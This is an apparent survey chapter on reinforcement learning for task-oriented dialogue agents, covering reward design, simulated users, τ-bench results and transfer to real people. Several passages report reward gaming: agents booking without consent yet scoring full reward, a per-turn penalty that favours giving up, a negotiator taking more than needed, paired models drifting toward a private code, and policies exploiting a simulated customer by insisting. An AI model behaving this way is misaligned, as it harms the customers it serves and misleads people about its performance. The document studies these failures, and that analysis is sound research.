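In the abstract, Modecrua and colleagues attribute the loss to this mismatch. In their more detailed analysis, they attribute only 5% of the gap to it, 70% to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the run with outcome rewards, and 25% to updates on turns that did not affect the outcome. A low learning rate can explain why the agent failed to improve, but not why it would get worse. However, the fall from 58% to 54% is only eight conversations out of 200 and could be chance. The runs also differed in length, and ordinary GRPO with only an outcome reward also ended at 54%. So 14 points is better read as an upper limit on the harm from badly designed per-turn rewards than as a measurement of it.

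The results followed the same order in a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. It completed 63.8% of tasks before training, 64.6% with the outcome reward and 57.3% with the first per-turn scheme. The learning rates were closer this time, but the per-turn run lasted 116 steps against 60. Performance with the outcome reward also declined sharply after step 70.

To repair the scheme, Modecrua and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of turn correlated with success and set the rewards accordingly. Lookups now received no reward, and unneeded database changes received a penalty of 0.1. The researchers also reduced the weight of the outcome. The larger model then reached 69.5%, three conversations out of 200 better than with the outcome reward alone. For the smaller model they report 66.7%, the top of a range that starts at 59.1%. Careful per-turn rewards seem to avoid the damage, but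 these results give little evidence that they work better than a single score at the end.

*MIMESIS* describes another way to assign credit more finely, without anyone having to set a reward for each kind of turn. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next reply, then writes a short note on how the agent could have answered better. The program compares how probable the agent's own words are with and without the note, and gives the strongest reinforcement to the words that the note makes more probable. Adding this method to GRPO raised the average score across eight environments from 29.5 to 31.1, and scores improved with each of nine simulated users that the agent had not trained with.

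## What counts as success, and who the model talks to in training

Policy-gradient training adjusts the model to increase its average reward over conversations with a training partner. The developers choose both the reward and the partner, and these choices largely determine what the model learns.

### Success as a property of the outcome

Task success is a score for the outcome of a whole conversation, measured against what the user wanted. Write $g$ for the user's goal, $s_T$ for the state of the world when the conversation ends (in practice, the contents of a database) and $m$ for the facts the system has told the user. In the simplest form,

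$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_T \text{ and } m \text{ satisfy } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the *Zoolander 2* booking, $g$ includes two tickets and $s_T$ contains three, so $R = 0$. The wording affects the score only through the facts it conveys.

Judging success still requires knowing the goal $g$. A simulator samples the goal itself, so the training program can look it up. A real customer's goal is not recorded, so developers must ask the customer or use a measure that is easier to compute.

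### Similarity to a reference reply

One such measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. Suppose the clerk in the recorded dialogue said "Okay, I was able to book 2 tickets". The reply "Okay, I was able to book 3 tickets" matches seven of the eight words, while "Done, both seats are yours" matches none.

Strub and colleagues point out that BLEU is only a proxy for human judgement, so a higher score does not guarantee better text. BLEU also requires a recorded reply to compare with, and there is none once the model's own replies have made the conversation diverge from the recorded one.

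### Hand-written measures of a good utterance

A chatbot that makes small talk has no booking to check. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, worked on this case. Chatbots trained only to imitate film subtitles tended to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, or to exchange "See you later" for ever. Li and colleagues wrote three formulas for the quality of an utterance $a$ that follows the turns $p$ and $q$:

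$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s}\log P(s \mid a)$$

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_p, h_a)$$

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log P(a \mid p, q) + \frac{1}{N_q}\log P_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

The first reward, $r_1$, measures how easy the utterance is to answer. It is high when the supervised model assigns low probability $P$ to the replies in $S$, a list of $N_S = 8$ dull replies, where $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$. The second, $r_2$, penalises repetition by comparing the network's internal vectors for two successive turns of the same speaker. The third, $r_3$, rewards coherence. It is high when the utterance is probable given the conversation and a model that runs backwards can guess the previous turn from the utterance. The total reward is $0.25r_1 + 0.25r_2 + 0.5r_3$.

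Li and colleagues trained their model first by imitation, then with a coherence reward alone, and finally with all three measures in simulated conversations of up to five turns between two agents. Judges preferred the final model's five-turn conversations to the coherence-only model's in 72% of comparisons and preferred the coherence-only model's in 12%. Single replies were nearly even, with 40% for the final model and 36% for the coherence-only model. The final model had a lower BLEU score than the coherence-only model, 1.28 against 1.44, so choosing between them by BLEU would have meant picking the one whose conversations people liked less.

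Its simulated conversations also lasted longer (4.48 turns against 3.40), but this is weaker evidence. The researchers counted a conversation as over when an agent gave a dull reply from a list of eight phrases or repeated itself, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ already penalised similar behaviour.

The formulas also fail to penalize some obvious faults. In one conversation the agents kept asking each other's name and age, answering "Daniel" and "Twelve" each time. Each speaker's successive turns differed, so $r_2$ gave little penalty for repetition. Li and colleagues say that a hand-written reward cannot cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

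### Reward models trained on preferences

Developers of general chat assistants often use such human judgements indirectly. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a network learns to give each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A difference of 2 in the scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 88% of the time. Policy-gradient training then raises the score $r$, which serves as the reward. This reward can reflect tone, clarity and tact, which nobody has a good formula for.

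A reward model's score predicts approval and does not measure the outcome. The sentence "I have booked your two tickets for 9:25" gets the same score whether or not the booking exists, unless the reward model also receives the database as input. Preference data also usually consist of comparisons between single replies, which makes it hard to credit a question that prevents a mistake four turns later.

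Replacing the human raters with a language model introduces its own errors. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1's ratings of customer-service conversations with the human participants' ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed.

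### What actual rewards measure

Most task-oriented systems use some version of $R$, but the versions vary widely. Two designs matter here besides the phone-call, cinema and picture-guessing systems. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) trained one model to identify an unseen image by questioning another model that could see it. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built customer-service tests that many developers of language-model agents now use.

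| Task | Reward | What does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls (Williams and Zweig) | 1 for a completed task, 0 otherwise, discounted by 0.95 per turn | the caller's opinion of the conversation |
| Cinema tickets (Liu and colleagues) | +15 for success, −1 per turn | partial success, such as four details right out of five |
| Negotiation over items | value of the items won, or 0 without a deal | the other side's result, and honesty |
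| Object in a picture (Strub and colleagues) | 1 if a second model picks the right object | whether a person could follow the questions |
| Unseen image (Das and colleagues) | reduction in the error of the guess | whether words keep their usual meanings |
| Travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWOZ) | inform and success rates | party size, length of stay, manner |
| Customer service (Yao and colleagues) | 1 if the final database and the stated facts are right, 0 otherwise | consent, and any rule that leaves no trace in the database |

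Liu and colleagues count a dialogue as successful only if the system records every slot of the user's goal correctly, confirms those details, and makes an offer that the user accepts. Williams and Zweig multiply the reward by 0.95 for each turn, so a confirming question that takes one extra turn is worth asking only if it raises success from 90% to more than 94.7%. Liu and colleagues instead give 15 points for success and subtract 1 per turn, so the same question must raise success above 96.7%, leaving aside any further discounting.

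The per-turn penalty can also reward giving up. If a booking has a 20% chance of success and needs four more turns, continuing has an expected return of $0.2 \times 15 - 4 = -1$, so a system that can end the conversation does better by stopping. With a discounted reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, continuing always has a higher expected return than giving up, as long as success is possible.

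In negotiation, the reward depends on how good the deal is. In a widely used game, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points for the whole collection, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one player values only the hats and the other only the books, both can score 10. But if the model values only the hats and is trained only on its own score, it gets the same reward for a deal that also gives it half the books, which lowers the other player's score.

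In the picture game, the reward depends on how good the second model is. Strub and colleagues' guessing network picked the wrong object in 36.2% of test games, even though people had asked and answered the questions. A questioner as good as those people would therefore often get a reward of 0 because of the guesser's mistakes. Strub and colleagues added nothing else to the reward because extra terms can change which behaviour is best.

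Das and colleagues give a reward after every question and answer. The questioner starts from a one-sentence caption of an image, and after each answer it predicts a vector that describes the image. If $d_t$ is the distance between this prediction and the true vector after round $t$, the reward is $d_{t-1} - d_t$. With distances of 10, 8, 9 and 5, the three rewards are 2, −1 and 4. They add up to 5, the total reduction in distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. This reward doesn't require a definition of a good utterance like the one Li and colleagues wrote.

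MultiWOZ is a corpus of about 10,000 conversations between people about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. Its inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offers a place or train that meets the user's constraints. Its success rate also requires the system to supply every detail the user asked for. If the user wants a cheap Italian restaurant and its phone number, a dialogue in which the system offers the right restaurant but not the number counts toward the inform rate but not the success rate. As usually computed, neither rate checks the size of the party against the user's request, so a mistake like the *Zoolander 2* one would not lower either rate. Researchers also often compute both rates on recorded user turns, which stay the same even when the system gives a bad reply.

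### The database check in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues give the agent a score of 1 if the final database is identical to a target that the task's author prepared and the agent's messages contain the required text, and 0 otherwise. In one of their tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one request is possible, she prefers whichever saves more, but she wants to know both amounts. To score 1, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and include both "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its messages.

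This works only if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguity, and ran each of the 115 retail tasks more than 40 times to look for faulty tasks. The benchmark also has 50 airline tasks. A later version, τ²-bench, adds technical support for phones, where both the user and the agent can use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). It also supports separate checks of the agent's actions and messages, but *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that most tasks leave these checks out of the main reward.

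Because an average of these rewards does not show how consistent an agent is, Yao and colleagues also report the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of $k$ attempts. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on average, but fewer than 25% of them in all eight attempts.

### A booking that the user did not want

Suppose a customer asks about moving a flight from Friday to Saturday. The agent moves it at once and then mentions a $90 fee. The customer would have kept the Friday flight if told about the fee first. But the task's writer assumed that the customer wanted Saturday, so the database matches the target and the reward is 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient, and give the example of an agent that returns an item without the customer's explicit confirmation.

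Under the definition at the start of this section, the conversation failed because the customer's goal included a price limit. The database check estimates $R$ using only the part of $g$ that somebody wrote down in advance. Liu and colleagues' definition would handle this case better because it requires the user to accept an offer. However, a simulated user can refuse only for reasons in its program.

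The reward can be a poor estimate of success. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench and then judge the result. Participants judged 33% of the rewarded conversations to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the unrewarded ones to be successes. They were about as likely to call a conversation successful whether or not it had earned the reward.

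Both judgements can be wrong, however. The participants were acting out instructions and may not have noticed a wrong item in an order that was not really theirs. They could also answer "no" when the agent had refused a request that company policy forbids, although the database check counts such a refusal as a success. Later audits found faults in some of the tasks. Still, the results suggest that users can consider a conversation successful even when its reward is not 1.

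Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for violations in conversations that had earned the reward. Across three agents and two domains, between 27% and 78% of these conversations contained at least one violation, such as a forbidden action, a false statement about a rule or price, or a disregarded wish. A language model judged the conversations, and the researchers confirmed about 94% of the 131 airline cases they checked by hand. Disregarded wishes and unanswered questions made up only 2% to 11% of the violations in those cases, so outright neglect of what the customer had said was much rarer than violations overall.

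The definition of a violation matters too. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 conversations with a perfect τ²-bench score. One very common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same step, which few customers would notice or mind.

### Simulated users built from rules

A hand-written program takes less compute to run than any other training partner. Williams and Zweig's simulated caller took 314 lines of code and had about ten adjustable probabilities. It could use a nickname, ignore a question, volunteer information or give up, and sometimes it asked for a person who was not in the directory. Liu and colleagues' simulator had several personalities that differed in randomness and cooperativeness.

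Once such a program exists, running ten thousand conversations takes only a little computing time, and the true goal is always available for computing the reward. Most of the effort goes into writing the program, and much of that work has to be repeated for each new task. The program can't produce phrasings or reactions that its author did not provide for. Williams and Zweig both trained and tested their system on the same simulator, so their success rates don't measure how well it handles such phrasings or reactions.

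### Partners learned from recordings

When the recordings include the other side of the conversation, developers can train a partner model on them and then freeze it. They don't have to write rules for the partner, and it has a wider range of language, but its mistakes remain throughout training. Strub and colleagues' answering network was wrong on 21.5% of test questions. If its errors were independent, it would answer four questions in a row correctly 38% of the time. It was also trained on people's questions, so its answers may be less reliable when the model being trained asks unusual ones.

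Das and colleagues let both models keep learning after the supervised stage. This needs no additional human data, and each model can adapt to the other's weaknesses. However, neither model has a listener whose understanding of English is fixed. In a separate experiment without supervised training, they gave the two models symbols with no meaning, and the models developed a private code for shapes, colours and styles. Das and colleagues made the models exchange words instead of vectors partly to prevent the answering model from sending the description of the image directly.

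### Language models as users

A language model can play the customer from a paragraph of instructions, without task-specific code. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail conversation for GPT-4 to play the customer, on top of $0.38 for the agent. At that price, the customer's side of 10,000 training conversations would have cost $2,300. Prices have since fallen, and many developers now run an open model instead. Zhao and colleagues used a frozen DeepSeek model as the customer in their training.

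These simulated users write fluently but are not much like customers. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, 29% of people's turns were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained. The same agent earned the reward in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated user.

Zhou and colleagues combined six kinds of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. People compared with other people scored 92.7, and the best of 31 language models scored 76.0. Four models fine-tuned by other researchers to behave like users or characters scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2. A prompt describing the known differences between models and people made one model more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

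The agent's success rate also depends on which language model simulates the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. Success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulated users also represented some people better than others. On average, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed by 11.7 percentage points from its rate with speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points from its rate with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

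Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The user caused the failure in 62% of the conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated users. An agent trained with simulated users therefore probably gets too little practice with customers who misread, forget or only partly comply. Simulated users also make mistakes. In one τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer approved a replacement lamp without checking that it had the features the customer was supposed to want.

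### Real people

Training with real people avoids the errors of a simulated user, but it is slow. Seshadri and colleagues allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or about nine minutes per conversation. At that rate, people would have to spend roughly 1,500 hours to produce the 10,000 dialogues in some of Williams and Zweig's training runs. A model also makes many mistakes early in training, which gives paying customers a poor experience, so most developers would want to start with a competent supervised model.

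Recruited participants are an imperfect substitute for customers. They follow a goal on a card, lose nothing if the booking is wrong and are paid for finishing. Real customers have their own goals, but the developer has no written $g$ to check and has to rely largely on whether they report success at the end. A customer could report the unwanted Saturday flight as a failure, but one who has not yet noticed the third cinema ticket would still report a success.

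## How much the second stage gains against its training partner

Developers usually test a dialogue model with the same simulated partner it trained with, because the program is already available and can hold thousands of test conversations. The gain from the second stage is the model's success rate after reinforcement learning minus that of the supervised checkpoint, the copy saved at the end of the supervised stage. Developers cannot tell from this test how much of the gain comes from better conversation in general and how much from adjustment to that particular partner.

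### Phone calls with and without examples

Williams and Zweig first trained their phone-call system to imitate 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 example dialogues, drawn at random from their 21, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on up to 10,000 simulated calls. After every ten updates they froze the policy and measured how many of 500 test calls it completed. They ran the procedure ten times for each number of examples.

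The completion rates appear only as curves, which show that a few examples made learning faster and the runs more alike. Measurement error cannot explain a wide spread between runs, because a completion rate measured over 500 calls has a standard error of only 1.8 points when the true rate is 80%.

One of the example dialogues suggests why some runs without examples never found certain sequences of actions. A caller asks for Frank's mobile, but the directory has only a work number. The system has to offer that number, store the choice once the caller agrees, announce the call and place it. A policy that chose uniformly at random among 14 actions would get all four right about once in 38,000 attempts. The hand-written rules improve those odds by blocking impossible actions, but a single example gives the model the whole sequence.

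The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the first stage contributes to the second than of how much the second stage itself gains. The stages also overlapped, because the program resumed supervised training whenever the policy stopped reproducing its training examples.

### A gain that depends on how the model picks its words

Strub and colleagues report success in their picture-guessing game as a percentage of human performance, which they put at 84.4%. A score of 62.0% therefore means that the guessing network found the object in about $0.620 \times 84.4 = 52.3\%$ of games. The table shows results on pictures the model had not seen in training.

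| How the model picks words | Supervised, % of human | Reinforced, % of human | Supervised, % of games | Reinforced, % of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sampling | 45.0 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 52.3 |
| greedy | 46.9 | 57.5 | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| beam search | 53.0 | 53.2 | 44.7 | 44.9 |

Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. Beam search keeps several promising partial questions and looks for the most probable complete one. Reinforcement learning raises the share of games won by 14.3 percentage points with sampling and by practically nothing with beam search.

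The model sampled its questions during training, so the policy gradient improved sampling specifically. The supervised model gives some probability to many unsuitable words, and sampling picks one fairly often. On the test set, its sampled questions used 2,893 different words, while the reinforced model's used 1,194. Beam search already avoids improbable words, which is probably why it helps the supervised model so much.

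Beam search also has a fault that cancels much of what reinforcement teaches. It ranks candidates by their average log-probability per word, to avoid favouring short questions. Suppose the model has learned enough to guess, and gives the marker that ends the dialogue a probability of 0.4. Another candidate is "is it a ball?", whose four words and question mark have probabilities of 0.6, 0.99, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The whole question has a probability of only 0.043, but its average log-probability is −0.63, while the marker's is −0.92. Beam search therefore asks the question, although stopping is nine times as probable. Strub and colleagues found that beam search failed to end dialogues for this reason, because nearly every question starts with the predictable words "is it", which raise the average. A reinforced model that has learned when to stop therefore gets no benefit from this skill under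 beam search, and the extra questions tend to confuse the guesser.

A developer would use each model with the method that suits it best, so the relevant comparison is between 53.0% and 62.0%. This is a gain of 9 points on the researchers' scale and 7.6 points in games won. Strub and colleagues claim a 10% improvement over the supervised baseline, which is close to this gain and well below the 17-point gain measured with sampling alone. The margins they report, at most 0.3 points, come from repeating the sampling five times, so they do not include differences between training runs.

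Some of the gain comes from the model adapting to its partner. The reinforced model mostly asked about categories ("is it a person?") or absolute positions ("Is it left?"), which the answering network tends to get right. Its questions averaged 4.0 words, against 7.1 for the supervised model with beam search, which often repeated itself. In one game the supervised model asked "Is it a ball?" three times despite being told "no". The reinforced model sometimes stopped too early when a picture contained many objects of one kind.

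### Two models that learn together

In the experiment by Das and colleagues, the partner was learning too. They trained a questioner and an answerer on ten-round human dialogues from the training portion of a collection covering about 68,000 images, then switched gradually to reinforcement learning. At first they used the reward only for the tenth round of each dialogue and continued supervised training on the other nine. With each further pass through the data, they switched one more round to reinforcement. They rewarded each exchange only for its own round, because a single score for the whole dialogue did not distinguish good exchanges from bad ones.

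Das and colleagues tested the pair on about 9,500 other images from the same collection. After each round of dialogue, they ranked all the images by distance from the questioner's predicted vector and noted the correct image's position. By round ten, reinforcement had improved the correct image's percentile rank by over 3%, or roughly 285 places.

The versions differed more clearly in how they performed over the course of a dialogue than in their final scores. Every version improved on the initial caption during the first two or three rounds. Then all got worse except the pair in which both models and the image predictor had learned from reward. The supervised questioner tended to get stuck on the same question, and in one dialogue it asked "Are they wearing goggles?" four times in a row. The reinforced pair also repeated questions, but less often and usually two to five rounds apart. Das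 and colleagues suspect that mistakes accumulate in the supervised pair's dialogues, while the reinforced pair can steer the conversation away from them.

They also tried reinforcing only one of the two models, or both models without the image predictor. Neither did as well as training everything together, so the gain depends partly on the two models adapting to each other. The models still didn't develop a code that only they could understand, since people also identified images better from the reinforced pair's dialogues. When people read the dialogues and ranked 16 candidate images, the right one came 2.73rd on average with the reinforced pair and 3.70th with the supervised pair.

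The second stage, meanwhile, barely improved the answerer's imitation of human answers. Given 100 candidate answers to a recorded question, the answerer ranked the human's answer 21.83 on average before reinforcement and 21.54 after. A version that kept the supervised loss alongside the reward, with a tenth of its weight, reached 21.13.

### Cinema tickets, and why shorter is not always better

In *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of applying the reward to their ticket-booking system. Policy-only training updates just the last part of the network, which chooses the dialogue act. End-to-end training also updates the parts that read the customer's words and record the goal.

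The supervised model did poorly in live conversations, but success rose steadily under both methods as practice continued. End-to-end training reached a higher success rate and needed fewer turns per successful booking. Crowd workers rated the dialogues, and the methods came out in the same order.

This system's weak point was understanding the customer. In the 2018 experiments, it got all five slots right only about half the time in live conversation. Choosing better dialogue acts can prompt the customer to repeat something, but it cannot teach the network to understand phrasing it has never seen. In those later experiments, Liu and colleagues found that end-to-end reinforcement also improved how well the system tracked the customer's goal, even though the reward does not indicate which slot was wrong.

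In the 2018 experiments, Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning straight after the supervised stage with reinforcement learning after an extra 500 or 1,000 dialogues in which a teacher corrected the model. The corrected models succeeded more often, but the uncorrected model had the shortest successful dialogues. When the researchers read the dialogues, they found that the uncorrected model handled easy tasks well and failed the harder ones. Easy bookings take fewer turns, so a model that completes little else will have a low average length.

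This average can be misleading. Suppose half the tasks are easy and take five turns, and half are hard and take nine. One model completes 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so its successful dialogues average 5.4 turns. Another completes 90% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, so its average is 6.6. The second model looks worse on length alone, even though it is just as quick on every task and succeeds 75% of the time instead of 50%.

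The policy gradient may explain why reinforcement alone left the hard tasks unsolved. If the model almost never completes a certain kind of booking, its attempts contain almost no successes to strengthen. Each turn carries a one-point penalty, so the failed attempts differ in reward only because of their length, and training favours the shorter ones. A teacher's corrections supply the missing successes, which reinforcement can then strengthen.

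### Customer-service agents

The supervised stage of the language-model agents uses little data compared with their pretraining text. *MUA-RL* and UserRL, both from 2025, were among the first frameworks to use a language model as the customer in the training loop. *MUA-RL* used about 2,000 synthetic conversations for the supervised stage, then trained with GRPO on all 165 tasks of τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the customer. Eight attempts per task over 25 passes gave about 33,000 practice conversations. The reward was based only on the database. The developers had dropped the requirement to tell the customer certain facts because it interfered with learning to use the tools correctly.

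The results on τ²-bench are more informative than those on τ-bench, because the model had practised on the τ-bench tasks themselves. After both stages, the largest version (32 billion parameters) completed 67.3% of retail tasks, 45.4% of airline tasks and 28.3% of tasks in telecom, a domain it had not practised.

Zhao and colleagues started from the *MUA-RL* supervised data and gave each of their models 15,360 practice conversations. The supervised stage left the smaller model's average almost unchanged and lowered the larger model's by about a point (see the first section). Reinforcement learning on the final outcome then raised the smaller model's average by 12.0 points and the larger model's by 17.1. Measured from the original models, the gains were 12.5 and 15.9 points, so about a point of the larger model's second-stage gain only recovered what it had lost in the supervised stage.

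These averages are unusually stable across runs. Zhao and colleagues trained each version three times, evaluated the model after 120 steps each time, and got averages between 34.4% and 34.9% for the smaller model and between 42.4% and 42.6% for the larger. Scores on the individual test sets vary far more. All the reinforcement learning used airline and retail tasks from the original τ-bench.

| Test set | Tasks | 8 billion parameters: supervised → reinforced | 14 billion parameters: supervised → reinforced |
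|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 14.0 → 28.0 | 14.0 → 36.0 |
| τ-bench retail | 115 | 39.1 → 52.2 | 49.6 → 58.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 24.0 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 34.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 114 | 36.0 → 46.5 | 47.4 → 69.0 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 114 | 2.6 → 30.7 | 1.8 → 26.3 |
| τ³-bench airline | 50 | 16.0 → 39.3 | 22.0 → 40.0 |
| τ³-bench retail | 114 | 40.4 → 50.0 | 43.0 → 64.6 |
| τ³-bench telecom | 114 | 28.9 → 29.8 | 16.7 → 50.6 |
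| τ³-bench bank | 97 | 3.1 → 3.4 | 4.1 → 3.8 |

Airline and retail scores rose on every version of the benchmark, by between 4 and 23 points. The smallest rise could be chance, since 4 points on 50 tasks is two tasks and Zhao and colleagues tested the supervised checkpoint only once. Telecom scores improved greatly in three of four cases without any practice in that domain, but the smaller model's score barely changed on the τ³ version. In the bank domain, where the agent must also find the relevant rules in an unstructured collection of documents, both models completed three or four of the 97 tasks before and after the second stage.

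The 30-billion-parameter airline agent of Modecrua and colleagues also started from a supervised checkpoint, so its ten-point rise with multi-turn GRPO and an outcome reward is a gain from the second stage. (Their 4-billion-parameter model had no separate supervised stage.) The rise amounts to 20 conversations in 200, which is about twice its standard error if we treat the conversations as independent. The simulated customer was DeepSeek-V3 in training and GPT-4.1 in the test, so the gain at least carried over to a different simulated customer.

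The better-scoring agent was also more consistent. It completed 44% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with 30% for the version trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Learning from the customer's next reply

Zhao and colleagues' main proposal is a finer reward, which they call feedback-aware credit assignment. Their simulated customer writes a private label along with each reply, such as "confirm", "reveal a fact", "ask for clarification" or "challenge the solution". The agent never sees these labels. After the conversation, the training program scores them +1 for signs of progress, −1 for signs of friction and 0 for vague replies. It assigns each score to everything the agent did since the customer's previous message, a stretch that we can call a segment. It then compares the scores across the group of attempts at the same task:

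$$A_{k,q} = A^{o}_{k} + 0.5\,A^{p}_{k,q}$$

$A^{o}_{k}$ is the usual GRPO weight from the outcome of attempt $k$. $A^{p}_{k,q}$ is the score for segment $q$, normalised over all the attempts that reached that segment. The sum of the two is the weight on every word the agent wrote in that segment.

The labels are useful because outcomes often give no signal. During the smaller model's training, all eight outcomes were failures in 28% of the groups and successes in another 12%. For the larger model, the figures were 20% and 11%. The customer's reactions can still differ within such groups.

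With this method the smaller model averaged 40.6% and the larger 52.7%, which is 5.9 and 10.2 points more than with outcome rewards alone. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from telecom, where its score rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on τ²-bench and from 50.6% to 82.7% on τ³-bench. Over the other seven test sets, the method added an average of only 0.4 points to the larger model and 2.7 to the smaller. Outcome rewards had produced a much broader gain, adding 13.7 and 11.3 points over the same seven sets.

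Telecom is unusual because some of the tools belong to the customer. In one task, a customer complains of slow mobile data, and the phone is restricted to 2G. An agent that tries to check the network setting itself gets an error, because only the customer can operate the phone. The agent trained with reaction labels made two such mistakes, then told the customer what to do, and the customer fixed the problem. The agent trained on outcomes alone made five, which reached the error limit and ended the conversation just before the final test.

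This pattern was common. In a comparison of two of the larger models on τ²-bench telecom, the agent trained with reaction labels completed 73 tasks that the other agent failed, and in 68 of those the other agent had reached the error limit. A 57-point rise may therefore come largely from letting customers operate their own phones. Zhao and colleagues do not credit the labels alone, because both agents made such errors and the benchmark sets the error limit.

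Control runs with the smaller model suggest that the content of the reactions matters. One run with correct labels averaged 39.4%, against 34.7% with the outcome alone. Random labels gave 32.7%, labels shifted by one segment gave 33.9%, and reversed labels gave 15.1%. But the method relies on a simulated customer to label each reply on request, which real customers don't do. A program would have to infer their reactions from their words, and Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

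### The size of the gains

Percentage-point gains are hard to compare when models start from different success rates, so the last column of the next table gives the share of the supervised model's failures that reinforcement learning removed. For example, a rise in success from 58% to 68% removes 10 of 42 points of failure, or 24%. The table leaves out negotiation, where the score is points won, and MultiWOZ, where success rates often come from recorded user turns.

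| Experiment | Supervised | Reinforced | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture game, sampling (Strub and colleagues) | 38.0% | 52.3% | +14.3 | 23% |
| Picture game, best decoding for each model | 44.7% | 52.3% | +7.6 | 14% |
| Picture game, beam search | 44.7% | 44.9% | +0.2 | under 1% |
| Nine service test sets, 8 billion parameters, outcome reward (Zhao and colleagues) | 22.7% | 34.7% | +12.0 | 15% |
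| The same with 14 billion parameters | 25.4% | 42.5% | +17.1 | 23% |
| 8 billion parameters, with reaction labels | 22.7% | 40.6% | +17.9 | 23% |
| 14 billion parameters, with reaction labels | 25.4% | 52.7% | +27.3 | 37% |
| Airline service, multi-turn GRPO, outcome reward (Modecrua and colleagues) | 58.0% | 68.0% | +10.0 | 24% |
| Airline service, recalibrated per-turn rewards | 58.0% | 69.5% | +11.5 | 27% |
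| Airline service, ordinary GRPO | 58.0% | 54.0% | −4.0 | none |

A typical successful second stage adds between 8 and 18 points and removes between a seventh and a quarter of the failures. The range is similar for a small recurrent network in 2017 and for language models in 2026, though the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence. The published figures probably overstate the gains somewhat, because researchers have more reason to write up a training run that worked than one that ended like the run in the last row.

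Conversations usually get shorter as well, even when the reward does not penalize length. Liu and colleagues subtracted a point for every turn, but Strub and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues did not. In Zhao and colleagues' repeat of the smaller model's training with reaction labels, the average conversation fell from about 10.5 segments in the first 40 steps (53,935 segments in 5,120 conversations) to 9.5 in the last 40 (48,887 segments in the same number of conversations). These averages include failed conversations, so they did not fall merely because the agent succeeded only at short tasks. Modecrua and colleagues describe a larger drop in a task where a customer uses flattery to push for flight cancellations. The agent failed this task in 56 turns before training and completed it in 28 afterwards. That is a single conversation chosen as an illustration, so the fall of about a tenth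 is a safer guide to the average effect of training.

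## Whether the gains carry over to people

Few researchers have measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning remains when people replace the simulated partner. Their results range from a clear improvement to a small loss.

### Exploiting a partner and learning a skill

Partner exploitation means raising the reward through behaviour that works only on the particular training partner. Write $J(\pi, u)$ for the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns with partner $u$. The gain from the second stage with that partner is

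$$G(u) = J(\pi_{\text{reinforced}}, u) - J(\pi_{\text{supervised}}, u).$$

Training can teach the model a skill, such as checking the date before it books, which makes $G$ positive with the training partner, other simulators and people. It can also teach the model to exploit its training partner, which makes $G$ large with that partner but close to zero or negative with any other partner. The same model can learn some of both.

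Suppose a customer wants to book an evening film, and the system can either ask which time suits them or keep offering the 9:25 showing. Asking leads to a correct booking 80% of the time, with both simulated customers and real ones. Insisting works 90% of the time with a simulated customer that usually gives in at the second offer, but only 50% of the time with people, some of whom hang up. A supervised model that asks half the time and insists half the time succeeds in 85% of simulated conversations and 65% of real ones. Policy-gradient training against the simulated customer moves the model towards insisting. Once it always insists, its success rate has risen by 5 points in simulation, to 90%, but fallen by 15 points with people, to 50%.

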